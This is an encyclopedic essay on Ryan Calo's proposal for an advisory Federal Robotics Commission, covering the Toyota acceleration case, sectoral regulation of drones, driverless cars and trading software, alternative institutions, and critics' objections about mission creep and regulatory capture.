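# Ryan Calo's case for a Federal Robotics Commission

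## The problem Calo saw in 2014

The Federal Robotics Commission is a proposed United States government agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. Ryan Calo, then an assistant professor at the University of Washington School of Law, set out the idea in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a September 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In what he called a tentative thesis, he argued that very different robots raise related problems for law and policy, and that the public bodies facing those problems have little relevant expertise and acquire it slowly. A small standing body of engineers and lawyers could advise them all, and it would not write rules about robots, at least at first.

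Calo's proposal responds to the United States' practice of overseeing technology by sector. Software falls under whichever agency is responsible for the thing that contains it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, handles the software in cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles the software in drones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading programs, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) radios, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) surgical robots. By 2014, several states had also passed laws on driverless cars and others on drones, and Virginia required insurers to cover care that a doctor delivers remotely through a robot. Calo called this activity "hopelessly piecemeal". He observed that drones and driverless cars raise similar questions of safety, privacy and public unease,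 yet officials discussing one rarely mentioned the other.

Agencies also differ in their powers. Enforcement agencies such as the SEC, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (which handles consumer protection) can investigate breaches of the law and bring cases or impose penalties. Advisory agencies study issues, make recommendations and bring people together, but they cannot make binding rules or punish anyone. Calo wanted an advisory agency, and his Brookings paper described a general enforcement regime for robotics as highly undesirable at such an early stage.

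### Toyota and the call to NASA

Calo began with the Toyota Camry. From the 2002 model year, it used sensors, a motor and software instead of a mechanical linkage to connect the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls engine power by letting in air. Between January 2000 and January 2010, NHTSA received about 2,600 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The agency traced some incidents to floor mats that trapped the pedal and others to pedals that stuck, and Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for the two faults. Outside experts suspected that software caused the rest.

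NHTSA was poorly equipped to find out. Henry Waxman, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to the Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, on 22 February 2010 that, according to the agency's own officials, it employed no electrical or software engineers. It had investigated Toyota's electronic throttle only once, in 2004. That inquiry opened with 37 complaints, but the lead investigator soon narrowed its scope, which excluded 27 of them. He left out the longer episodes in which the brakes seemed not to work, because the agency assumed that a driver could always stop the car by braking. He admitted to a Toyota official by e-mail that "I'm not very knowledgeable on this system." The agency closed the inquiry within five months without consulting outside specialists. LaHood rejected the charge of incompetence. He told a congressional hearing that NHTSA had 125 engineers,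 some with electrical expertise, as WardsAuto reported in *DOT's LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*.

Congress nevertheless asked for a study of the electronics, and in March 2010 NHTSA turned to NASA, whose engineers write software for spacecraft. After ten months of work, the U.S. Department of Transportation released the results on 8 February 2011, and LaHood declared: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA could only advise by reporting what it found, whereas NHTSA had enforcement powers. It had pressed Toyota into recalls and, during 2010, collected $48.8 million in penalties over the timing of several of them.

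Calo did not question the finding and wrote that NASA "was able to clear Toyota's software", but he was troubled by the reliance on NASA. The agency could interrupt its work on Mars robots to examine an occasional Toyota, but not every time a regulator encountered a complicated machine, and driverless cars would run on far more complicated software than a 2010 sedan.

NASA's engineers had claimed much less than LaHood did. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) described two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. Two faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a real press of the pedal, or the main processor could malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it. The engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to the second failure and found none. But they wrote that this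 absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", since no reasonable amount of testing can show that software so complex is free of errors. Their conclusion about the code applied only to one four-cylinder 2005 Camry, the tools they had used, and defects that would cause acceleration on their own. They did not study faults related to timing margins. They did have some evidence against the electronic explanation. Complaints rose after bursts of publicity but did not consistently rise when a model received the new throttle, and warranty records lacked the error codes that faulty pedals should have left.

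Two and a half years later a jury heard a different account, in a case about a fatal crash in Oklahoma. In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, lost control of a 2005 Camry as she left a highway. The car hit an embankment, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Koopman (2014), a computer engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, pointed out that neither of Toyota's recalls covered that model year. In October 2013 the jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* awarded $3 million. It was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate on its own, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Toyota settled before the jurors could add punitive damages.

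Much of the technical case came from Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by the plaintiffs. The Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks. One of them, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets, used the pedal position to calculate how far the throttle should open. It also ran the processor's fail-safes. The operating system kept a record of which tasks were running. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the jury, Barr argued that one flipped bit in that record could stop Task X. The motor would then keep following the last throttle command, and the pedal would have no effect. The fail-safes would not work either, because they were part of Task X.

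According to Barr, NASA had looked for a failure of this kind but relied on wrong information. Toyota had told NASA that the processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but the 2005 Camry's could not. NASA's engineers did list such correction among the car's defences. Toyota had also told them that the software used at most 41 per cent of its stack, while Barr put the figure at 94 per cent. The stack is the memory in which a processor keeps track of unfinished work, and it can corrupt neighbouring data if it overflows. NASA also never saw the source code of the second chip, whose job was to check on the first, and Toyota had no copy of it either.

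None of this proves that software caused the crash. Barr was a paid expert for one side, and he conceded he could not identify the particular defect with certainty, because restarting the car wipes the evidence. His theory also requires that Bookout already had her foot on the brake when Task X stopped running and never fully lifted it, because the second chip would cut the throttle if the driver pressed or released the brake after that. Toyota's lawyers suggested she had pumped the wrong pedal, but she left a 150-foot skid mark, and her lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of both Toyota and NHTSA, that the jury's decision rested partly on the skid marks. The jury was split, with at least nine members in favour, the minimum for a verdict in Oklahoma. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toyota settles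 acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

The trial undermines Calo's anecdote but strengthens the complaint he drew from it. NASA had not cleared the software, and very able engineers on loan worked for ten months without correcting a mistaken belief about the car's memory. A permanent staff could have gone back to the code when new evidence came in. NASA's one recommendation to NHTSA also supports his complaint. It was that the agency consider the controls on safety-critical functions already used in railways, aerospace, the military and medicine. Calo thought the existing system prevented knowledge from passing between sectors in this way.

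But NASA lacked more than expertise. Barr's team spent about 18 months with the code, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could question Toyota's engineers under oath. An advisory agency, like NASA, would have depended on what the manufacturer chose to tell it, unless an enforcement agency lent it the power to demand documents. Calo did not discuss this problem. He mentions neither the trial nor Barr, and the facts he had in 2014 gave him little reason to consider it.

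### Three properties that robots share

Calo needed more than the example of a car with a bad throttle to justify treating drones, trading programs and surgical machines as a single subject. He relied on three properties, each of which strains an assumption lawyers ordinarily make.

Embodiment is a robot's capacity to act on the world physically, or at least directly, and so to injure people. Calo calls robots "software that can touch you". Courts and legislators have been lenient about the harms software does, on the assumption that people lose data, money or privacy when it fails. Under the economic loss doctrine, for example, a writer whose word processor destroys a document usually cannot sue its maker, but the doctrine does not protect the maker when a glitch causes bodily injury. Because the definition of embodiment includes direct action as well as physical action, a trading program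 can count as a robot even though it touches nobody.

Emergence is useful behaviour that a system's operators could not have predicted. Calo mentions Kiva Systems, whose robots organise Amazon's warehouses in ways no human would. Amazon bought the company for that reason. Emergence is a problem for criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) because both assign blame based on what somebody intended or could have foreseen.

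Calo's example is a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random things on Amazon. It could order something that is legal where the seller is and illegal where Kazemi lives. Under a statute that requires intent, a prosecutor must show that Kazemi meant to buy that item. He did not choose it and may not have known about it until it arrived. The program selected it, but a program cannot be put on trial and has no intentions that a court would recognise. So a forbidden purchase has taken place without anyone having the intent that the offence requires.

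Calo is right to say only that "many statutes" would fail to reach Kazemi, because some offences require no intent and others require only recklessness. A prosecutor might well consider it reckless to let a program buy from a catalogue as large as Amazon's. And if Kazemi opened the parcel, recognised the contents and kept them, he would from then on possess them knowingly. The case is also not a very good example of emergence as Calo defines it, because Kazemi deliberately made the program unpredictable. A program that learned to find bargains, some of which turned out to be contraband, would fit better.

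Calo expected "victims without perpetrators", people injured by robots with no one to take the blame. He thought that uncertainty about liability could lead owners to overuse dangerous robots if they escape liability, or to avoid useful ones if they fear unlimited liability.

Social meaning, the last of the three, is people's tendency to react to robots as if a person were present. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a military robot. Lawyers divide the world into persons and things, and Calo thought they would have to revisit that division in matters such as punishment and damages. He did not work through a case, though, and this is the least developed part of his argument.

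### Five alleged errors

Calo then went through five technologies in which, by his account, ignorance of robotics had already led officials astray.

Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011, and it defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence takes the place of a human operator in any respect. An ordinary car with a crash-avoidance system that brakes for sudden obstacles would have met this definition, and so would one with anti-lock brakes, according to Brookings' *The Need for a New Agency to Regulate Robots*, a commentary on the paper. Owners or makers of cars already on sale would have faced heavy obligations, so the state had to repeal the definition and write another. This is the clearest of the five cases, because nobody defends the original wording. It is also the one in which the existing system fixed the mistake, after outside commentators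 had pointed it out. Calo also worried about the social meaning of driverless cars. They might greatly reduce deaths but still cause a few of a new kind, and one story about a car that hit a stroller to avoid a shopping cart could turn the public against all of them.

Calo accused the FAA of missing the privacy issue with drones. Its officials at first avoided the issue, saying their expertise was in safety, not civil liberties, and took it up only under heavy outside pressure. Calo attributed this to inexperience with the social meaning of drones, since people can picture a drone watching them in a way that they can't picture online tracking. The agency's legal mandate could explain it equally well, and advice about robots would not have changed that mandate. Calo also thought the FAA's policy on commercial drones was arbitrary, as an administrative law judge had found, and noted that its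 plans seemed to rule out the autonomous navigation that Amazon wanted for deliveries. Legislators had made a related mistake by writing drone laws that covered only unmanned aircraft, which left the police free to use a wall-climbing robot with a camera.

Calo criticized the SEC for being slow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the stock market lost a significant share of its value within minutes, and four years later the agency seemed to him no closer to a solution for high-speed trading. He also described a hypothetical case, similar to that of the shopping bot, in which a learning program combines innocuous data with public information and arrives at what would otherwise count as inside information. Its owners profit without understanding how it works. Because the SEC's rules require that a trader be "aware" of the problem with the information, the owners might never face prosecution.

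Most radios keep to a fixed frequency to avoid interfering with others, but a cognitive radio picks its own frequency and power from moment to moment. It could relieve crowded airwaves by using an emergency channel when the emergency services are not using it. It could also fail to leave the channel when they need it, or a hacker could trick it into operating in San Francisco as if it were in the mountains of Colorado. The FCC had been considering the technology for ten years. Researchers at universities and at Microsoft said that safeguards were feasible, while established operators and the Navy said that the risk of interference remained too high. Calo doubted that the FCC could tell who was right. An independent adviser would clearly have been useful here, although some of the delay may have come from strong interests on both sides, which an adviser would not remove.

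Some critics thought that the FDA, by contrast, had approved surgical robots too quickly, by analogy with laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. In his Brookings paper, Calo traced the resulting malpractice suits to differences between robotic and laparoscopic surgery. For instance, if a robot glitches, the surgeons must continue by hand while the patient stays under anaesthetic for longer. The lawsuits are allegations, however, and Calo cited no comparison of injury rates.

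Calo blamed some agencies for slowness and one for haste. He saw no contradiction, since officials who do not understand a machine may either stall or use the wrong analogy. That is plausible, but it makes his diagnosis hard to refute, because almost any unpopular decision about a robot will fit it. He also offered no comparison to show that a better-informed agency, with the same statutes and lobbyists, would have decided differently. Of his five cases, Nevada is the only one where it is fairly clear that such an agency would have.

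### Driverless cars and drones after 2014

The FAA later loosened its restrictions on commercial drones. Its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and lets a certified pilot fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds, within sight, without a special exemption. The rule did not address privacy. Amazon obtained a certificate for drone deliveries in 2020. In August 2025 the agency proposed a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which any sizable delivery service would need. The FAA could draft this rule because it had acquired much of the technical knowledge that Calo found missing, though that took more than a decade.

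NHTSA's record is more mixed. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and that year it appointed Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies autonomous machines, as a safety adviser. As of autumn 2025, however, it had no federal standard for how well driving software must drive, and the states largely decided whether driverless cars could use their roads. The crash reports give its staff far more information than the investigators had in 2004. But the reports still come from the companies, and an official who wants to know why a car acted as it did has to understand the software or rely on the manufacturer's explanation.

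## What the commission would do, and who else could do it

Calo presented the commission as a thought experiment and described its design only briefly. It would begin with a handful of engineers, trained in fields such as computer science, mechanical engineering and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use machines and respond to them), working with experts in law and policy. He cited as a precedent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which employs economists and technologists as well as lawyers. He wanted no special rules for robots at this stage and no default ban on particular uses, because robotics was still a young industry outside factories and the armed forces.

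In his Brookings paper, Calo listed six tasks for the commission. It would channel federal money into basic robotics research and attract skilled technologists who might otherwise avoid government. It would advise other federal agencies, as well as federal, state and local lawmakers. It would convene companies, officials, academics and non-profit groups from the United States and abroad. In cases involving complex interactions between software and hardware, it would file amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, in which an outsider to a lawsuit offers the judges information or arguments.

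A few well-chosen people could do most of this. Funding research is the exception, since a grant programme needs staff to judge proposals and track the money. A body as small as the one Calo proposes could probably only tell larger funders where the gaps were.

### A drone-delivery question, step by step

Calo complained that the FAA refused Amazon's drone deliveries because it did not know how to respond. He did not describe how the commission would handle such a request, but his list of its tasks makes the process fairly clear. Suppose Amazon asks in 2014 to let a drone fly itself to a customer's garden, out of sight of any pilot. The FAA has long experience with crewed aircraft but very little with aircraft that steer themselves, so it sends the question to the commission.

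The engineers would ask how the drone detects a power line or a low-flying helicopter, what it does if it loses its satellite signal or someone sends it a false one, and whether any test can reveal how the software will behave in a situation its designers did not foresee. Staff who had already advised NHTSA on driverless cars would know some of the answers, because the two machines rely on similar sensors. The specialist in human-computer interaction would warn that people on the ground will notice a camera, whatever it is for. The lawyers would work out which privacy questions the FAA had the authority to consider.

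The commission might then report that trials over farmland were reasonable but that no drone could reliably avoid other aircraft above a city. It could steer research money towards that problem and bring Amazon, airline pilots and privacy groups together before the FAA drafted a rule. A state legislature writing its own drone law could ask for the same advice. If a dispute reached a judge, the commission could explain the technology in a brief. One such case, in 2014, arose after the FAA tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for flying a small foam plane recklessly. The argument was largely about whether a model plane counts as an aircraft.

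The FAA would still make the decision and could ignore the commission's advice. The commission would have no more power to make Amazon hand over its code than NASA had with Toyota. But if the FAA refused, it could give Amazon a reason that engineers could address.

### One body or many

A few months after the Brookings paper, Calo (2015) argued in *A new regulatory agency for autonomous technology is needed first* that states and cities whose officials do not understand automation would have two bad choices. They could either take Google's word that its driverless cars were safe or block the cars altogether. This supports having more expertise in government, but does not show that the expertise should be in a single agency.

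Calo conceded that existing institutions could store the knowledge. He named the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from members of Congress. But he thought that scattering experts among them would make less and less sense if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting. He also thought that bodies that advise on one subject, such as standards, or serve one client, such as Congress, would find it awkward to start advising everybody. And he wanted the commission to be the start of an agency that might one day have a large role in regulating robots, an ambition that worries some of his critics.

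Calo added two practical reasons for a commission in January 2018, when he proposed a California Robotics Commission to the Little Hoover Commission, a state body that examines how California's government works. He wrote in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* (2018) that it would be "prohibitively expensive" for every agency that deals with AI to hire its own experts, whereas one commission could support them all. He also believed, from his own experience, that technologists would find such a commission more interesting than a technical post inside another agency. The state commission would, for instance, help San Francisco decide about delivery robots on its pavements and the motor vehicle department decide about driverless trucks. It would make no rules, "at least not in the short term".

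The argument from cost is good for occasional needs. A city that deals with delivery robots only once needs an engineer for a few weeks, not a department. The argument is weaker for an agency that deals with such machines every day, which would need its own engineers, if only to judge the advice it receives. On recruitment, Calo offered little beyond his impression that the job would be attractive. In a footnote to the Brookings paper, he invited readers to imagine how cool it would be to say they worked there.

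Each alternative would do part of the job. OSTP works close to the president and coordinates science policy across departments, and for a time it employed a serious roboticist, Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania. But it is small, and other agencies listen to it mainly when the president takes an interest. NIST could test a company's claims about a machine in its laboratories, but it has little to do with liability, privacy or the other legal questions that Calo wanted lawyers and engineers to study together.

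The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closest to what Calo had in mind. Congress created it in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, and a board of senators and representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw its work. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans won control of both houses. The Fiscal Times (2014) compared Calo's proposal to the OTA within weeks of its publication, and Calo wrote that one version of his thought experiment would revive the OTA and put it in charge of emerging technology. The law that established the OTA is still in force, so Congress would only have to fund it. In 2019 the House included $6 million for this in a spending bill, but the final law left it out. A revived OTA would still work for Congress, however, so the FAA could not send it a question about Amazon.

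Frank Tobe, the publisher of a robotics news site, objected that much of the work was already under way. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), he wrote that Calo had not mentioned the National Robotics Initiative, a research programme involving several agencies, the two congressional caucuses on robotics and unmanned systems, OSTP's coordinating work, or the national robotics roadmap. Tobe thought that working apart from these efforts would waste an opportunity for the whole field. His criticism is fair on research funding, which Calo wanted the commission to provide and the initiative already provided. But nothing Tobe listed was meant to advise regulators on whether a particular machine was safe, or to help courts understand one.

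### Mannes's menu of options

Aaron Mannes made a much fuller comparison in *Institutional Options for Robot Governance* (2016). He called Calo's argument compelling and asked what political science and officials' experience suggested about carrying it out. Mannes was then a policy fellow at the Department of Homeland Security but wrote in a personal capacity. He expected government to have four jobs: supporting research, regulating, managing crises and adjusting to broad social change. For these jobs, he compared the following options, which governments could combine.

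| Option in Mannes | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Costs nothing; agencies keep their existing relationships | Agencies may adapt too slowly |
| New agency | Central expertise and fresh ideas | Expensive, slow to become effective, likely to get into turf disputes |
| Existing agency takes the lead | Cheaper and quicker than a new one | No agency has all the skills, and the job may not suit its culture |
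| Team that simulates robot crises | Cheap; threatens nobody's turf | Little immediate use to regulators |
| New congressional committee | More expertise and oversight in Congress | One more committee for agencies to answer to |
| Congressional agency, like the OTA | Better information for Congress | Expensive to set up |
| White House council | Cheap; draws on experts already in government | May clash with existing councils |
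| White House "czar" | Cheap; can press for quick action on one problem | Needs the president's support; poor at long-term work |
| Temporary commission | Cheap; gives the president new information and options | May not help with immediate concerns |

Mannes was wary of the new agency. It would need offices, hiring criteria, a career path that could attract good people, and its own budget, procurement and public affairs staff. He estimated that it might take "the better part of a decade" to make a positive contribution. Once it was running, other agencies might ignore it if the law gave it no formal role, or resist it as a threat to their independence if the law did. He still thought that a committed president or cabinet member could overcome these difficulties.

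Calo's commission could be ignored, since he gave it no right to be consulted. But the law can require an agency to answer advice without requiring it to follow that advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, cannot give orders to the Department of Transportation, but the department must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses them. A similar duty for the agencies it advised would have suited Calo's commission well.

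Mannes's estimate of a decade is harder to assess because he did not show how he arrived at it, but there has since been a partial test. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and within about a year its staff had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A small technical team can evidently be useful much sooner than Mannes feared. But this team joined an agency that already had a payroll, lawyers and laboratories, so its speed is better evidence for giving an existing agency the lead than for creating a new one.

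Mannes also found that the larger regulators were more capable than Calo had suggested. The FDA's centre for medical devices had 1,800 employees, including several hundred in a laboratory for regulatory science, and was hiring more software specialists. He expected the FAA and NHTSA to develop the skills they needed too, with some difficulty. He worried more about small agencies where robots would be a minor part of the work, and these would probably have benefited most from the commission.

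On research, he preferred the scattered system that Calo wanted to coordinate. When one American agency backs the wrong approach, another may back the right one, whereas Japan's ministries had been able to veto one another's changes of direction. But he noted that research agencies had a network of councils for comparing notes, and that regulators apparently had nothing like it. He wasn't sure how much regulators would gain from one, because the FDA's surgical robots and NHTSA's cars might be too different for useful discussion, except on general questions such as how to evaluate an autonomous system. If he was right, Calo's case for treating robots as one subject is stronger for testing methods than for particular machines.

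The officials Mannes interviewed disagreed. One, an unnamed Obama administration official, asked why the government should duplicate the National Science and Technology Council, which the White House already used to coordinate science policy, and doubted that a separate commission could balance regulation with commercial opportunity as well as the council could. "At this time I don't see the role for a Federal Robotics Commission," the official said. Lynne Parker, who ran the National Science Foundation's division for intelligent systems, saw an advantage in a central resource for all the agencies, because "everyone is solving the problem for their own mission". Both could be right, since the first official was defending the administration's arrangements and Parker was describing what they left out. In 2021 Parker became the first director of a White House office that coordinated federal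 work on AI.

### Calo's later position

Calo kept recommending the commission for several years. Around the time a new edition of the robotics roadmap came out in 2016, he still thought it "premature to write rules" for robots and AI. But Stanford CIS's *Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger of losing* also reports his suggestion that the commission could review computational systems to make sure they operated within the law. Such review is not among the six tasks, and it is closer to inspection than to advice.

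The next year, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) listed the commission as one option alongside a federal advisory committee on AI, a revived OTA, a larger OSTP or Congressional Research Service, and technical staff hired at every level of each branch of government. The last option is close to the arrangement he would soon tell California was too expensive. He seemed more neutral in this essay, but he had written it to map the debate without prejudging the answers, and by January 2018 he was again calling a standalone commission the most efficient way to build expertise.

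Calo did not mention the commission in two interviews about his book *Law and Technology*, which came out in November 2025. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), he called for much more technology assessment and wondered what the internet and AI would look like if the OTA had survived. In March 2026 he told UW News that government needed "truly top-notch expertise". *Book review* (Wu, 2026), a summary and critique of the book, mentions its discussion of the OTA's closure but not the commission.

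In *Law and Technology*, a Future Knowledge podcast episode about the book, fellow law professor Danielle Citron asked Calo how government could bring technology assessment back in-house. The question gave him an obvious chance to bring up the commission. He spoke of OSTP, the Congressional Research Service, the FTC's technologists and state attorneys general, and concluded, "I don't think there's any substitute for refunding OTA." He has not disowned the commission, and nobody asked him about it by name, but he now seems to put more weight on advising Congress than on advising agencies.

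### Who does the six tasks in 2026

Many agencies still fund robotics research, including the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, but the National Robotics Initiative has ended and the industry wants a successor. Recruitment of technologists is more scattered. TechCongress, a non-profit programme, places them with members of Congress, and in December 2025 the government announced a US Tech Force to place about 1,000 in federal agencies, typically for two years. The Tech Force is nearly the reverse of Calo's plan, because it spreads temporary staff among many agencies instead of building a permanent group in one.

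Congress has better technical advice than it did in 2014. Mannes thought a new OTA unlikely and suggested expanding the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 and now produces technology assessments like those the OTA used to write. But state legislatures drafting robot laws have no comparable federal adviser.

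Private groups do much of the convening, and most of it concerns manufacturing. A non-profit organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), not the government, created the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which is due to report in March 2027. SCSP (2026) announced the panel on 17 March, with SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, and Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, as co-chairs. According to DLA Piper's *Robotics Policy in Washington, DC*, the panel's themes include a national framework, a supply of skilled workers and stronger supply chains, but they do not include how a regulator should judge a delivery drone. DLA Piper is a law firm whose head of AI policy advises the panel.

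In February 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Bob Latta and Jennifer McClellan introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act. It would create an official advisory commission, much like the private panel, to recommend ways of making American robotics more competitive. In June it was still a bill, and Wang and Marsh (2026) argued in *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* that it would help start a national strategy.

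The robotics industry has asked for a more permanent body. On 26 March 2025 its trade group, the Association for Advancing Automation, called for a central federal robotics office and a commission of industry and academic leaders, in a statement in Today's Machining World (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the group justified the office by citing the growing sophistication of robots and foreign competition. In April 2026 the group's president told a House subcommittee that no federal office regularly considered robotics initiatives or dealt with the industry about them (Burnstein, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology*). He wanted the new office in the White House, and said the administration was considering an executive order that could appoint a central coordinator.

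Burnstein's account of the gap resembles Calo's, although it comes from a lobby that would benefit from filling it. Unlike Calo's commission, the office he described would mainly oversee a strategy of tax credits, training, research funding and government purchases of robots to catch up with China, which he said installs nearly ten times as many robots a year as the United States. Calo also wanted to promote the industry and feared that other countries would overtake the United States. But he cared at least as much about helping regulators and courts avoid mistakes, which Burnstein's plan hardly addresses beyond encouraging the industry to develop safety standards.

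For AI models, the closest existing body to Calo's commission is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Like the commission, it is an advisory agency that relies on technical staff. It is the industry's main government contact for testing models, which it does under voluntary agreements with their developers. It looks mainly for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has also evaluated Chinese models. The agreements show that companies will sometimes open their products to a body that cannot compel them, at least while they see some benefit in it.

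But the center works mainly on frontier AI, not robots. NHTSA and the FDA can consult NIST about standards and measurement, but otherwise they rely on their own staff, outside advisers and the manufacturers. Nobody has the job of sharing what one agency learns about a robot with the other, and that job was central to Calo's proposal.

Court briefs are also left to individual agencies. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, filed a brief in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants. The agency argued that the software's maker could be liable under those laws, and in July the judge allowed the case to proceed. The brief was about how to read a statute, while Calo had hoped for briefs that would also explain to judges how the machine worked.

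## Objections: growing powers, industry influence and the definition of a robot

Calo wrote in his Brookings paper that when he described the commission in public, people usually responded, "We need another federal agency? Really?" Adam Thierer made the fullest version of this objection in September 2014, the month the paper came out. He was a technology policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and published his critique on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against political control of technology. Thierer accepted some regulation, but thought governments should let people try new technologies by default and exhaust milder remedies, such as education and transparency, before imposing controls in advance.

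### Growing powers

Thierer expected mission creep, an agency's gradual gain of powers beyond those it started with. He argued that very few agencies start as pure advisers and never go on to regulate the subject they are named for, and he thought it "a bit disingenuous" of Calo to suggest that this one would remain an adviser. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, predicted that commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power, whatever Calo intended. It warned that the commission would affect robots as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had affected nuclear power.

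Calo half expected the commission to gain the powers Thierer feared, but the charge of disingenuousness is unfair because he said so openly. He wrote that the commission would make no rules "at least not in any initial incarnation". If robotics became as important as cars or railways, he added, the country would want "the kernel of an agency" that could later regulate it "in earnest".

Commissioners could not give themselves new powers, because a federal agency can make binding rules only where a statute allows it. Congress would have to grant those powers, as it sometimes does. In 1903 it created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate large companies and report to the president. In 1914 it merged the bureau into the new FTC, which could order firms to stop unfair practices. This example supports Thierer's argument much better than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, because that agency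 could license reactors from the start.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best counterexample, because it has not become a regulator in more than half a century. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974, so that it could criticise the department freely. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* put its staff at about 420. The board cannot give orders, but recipients had adopted 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed by August 2024, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

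The National Transportation Safety Board does more than advise. Pilots and mariners can appeal to it against penalties from the FAA and the Coast Guard, and its decisions bind those agencies. Raphael Pirker appealed his fine over the foam plane in this way. One of the board's judges threw out the fine in March 2014, but in November the full board reversed that decision and ruled that a model plane is an aircraft. The board has had this duty since its founding, so it is not an example of mission creep. The Commission on Civil Rights, which Congress set up in 1957 to investigate and report, has also kept its advisory role. When Congress wanted an agency to enforce the law on discrimination at work, it created a separate one.

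Thierer was therefore wrong that "we can bank on" the commission becoming a regulator. Still, the risk was greater for Calo's commission than for the NTSB, whose founders did not plan for it to regulate. An adviser can also gain influence without any new law. If the FAA approved every drone the commission recommended and refused the others, manufacturers would soon treat the commission's advice as a rule.

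Thierer also asked why the National Science Foundation or a panel drawn from many institutions could not provide the advice, if advice was all Calo wanted. "A single point of action is also a single point of failure," he wrote. Bad advice from one commission could indeed mislead the FAA and NHTSA at the same time. But the foundation mainly awards grants, and a panel that met a few times a year would struggle to review a manufacturer's code.

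### Industry influence

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Thierer's main example was the FCC, which he accused of letting broadcasters use regulation against new competitors for almost eight decades. *Regulatory Robophobia*, a 2015 Reason article by one of his Mercatus colleagues, described how the FCC tried to suppress cable television in the 1960s to protect established stations.

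His other example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In four decades it admitted no new major airline. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of it in 1977, came to believe that the only solution was to abolish it. Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978, and the board closed in 1985. Kahn had written that a commission responsible for an industry's performance faces "never completely escapable pressure to protect the health of the companies it regulates".

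Calo acknowledged in one sentence that regulatory capture happens, but left the subject to administrative law because he thought it had little to do with robotics in particular. A better reply would have been that his commission could not have kept any company out of a market, so companies would have had much less reason to capture it. The FCC, by contrast, could give a broadcaster a licence and refuse one to its rival, and the Civil Aeronautics Board could do the same with routes. The work of Calo's commission would also have covered industries with opposing interests. In the dispute over cognitive radio, for instance, Microsoft wanted the new technology and established operators did not.

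Yet the commission would have had some favours to grant. It would have handed out research money, and a favourable recommendation to the FAA could have been worth a great deal to Amazon. Calo also wanted it to promote robotics as an industry, which is awkward for a body that he called "neutral". The United States had tried that combination in the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear reactors and policed their safety. Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted, and its safety work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that worried Reason.

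An adviser that depends on industry for information is also open to its influence. The NTSB asks manufacturers and operators to lend their experts to its investigations, because they often know things that nobody else does. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 study of the board, found that this works well in most cases, despite "inherent conflicts of interest". The board's own staff write its conclusions, and it can expel a company that breaks the rules. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might still sway an investigation. In *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, the service reported that some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities. Calo's engineers would have needed similar sources.

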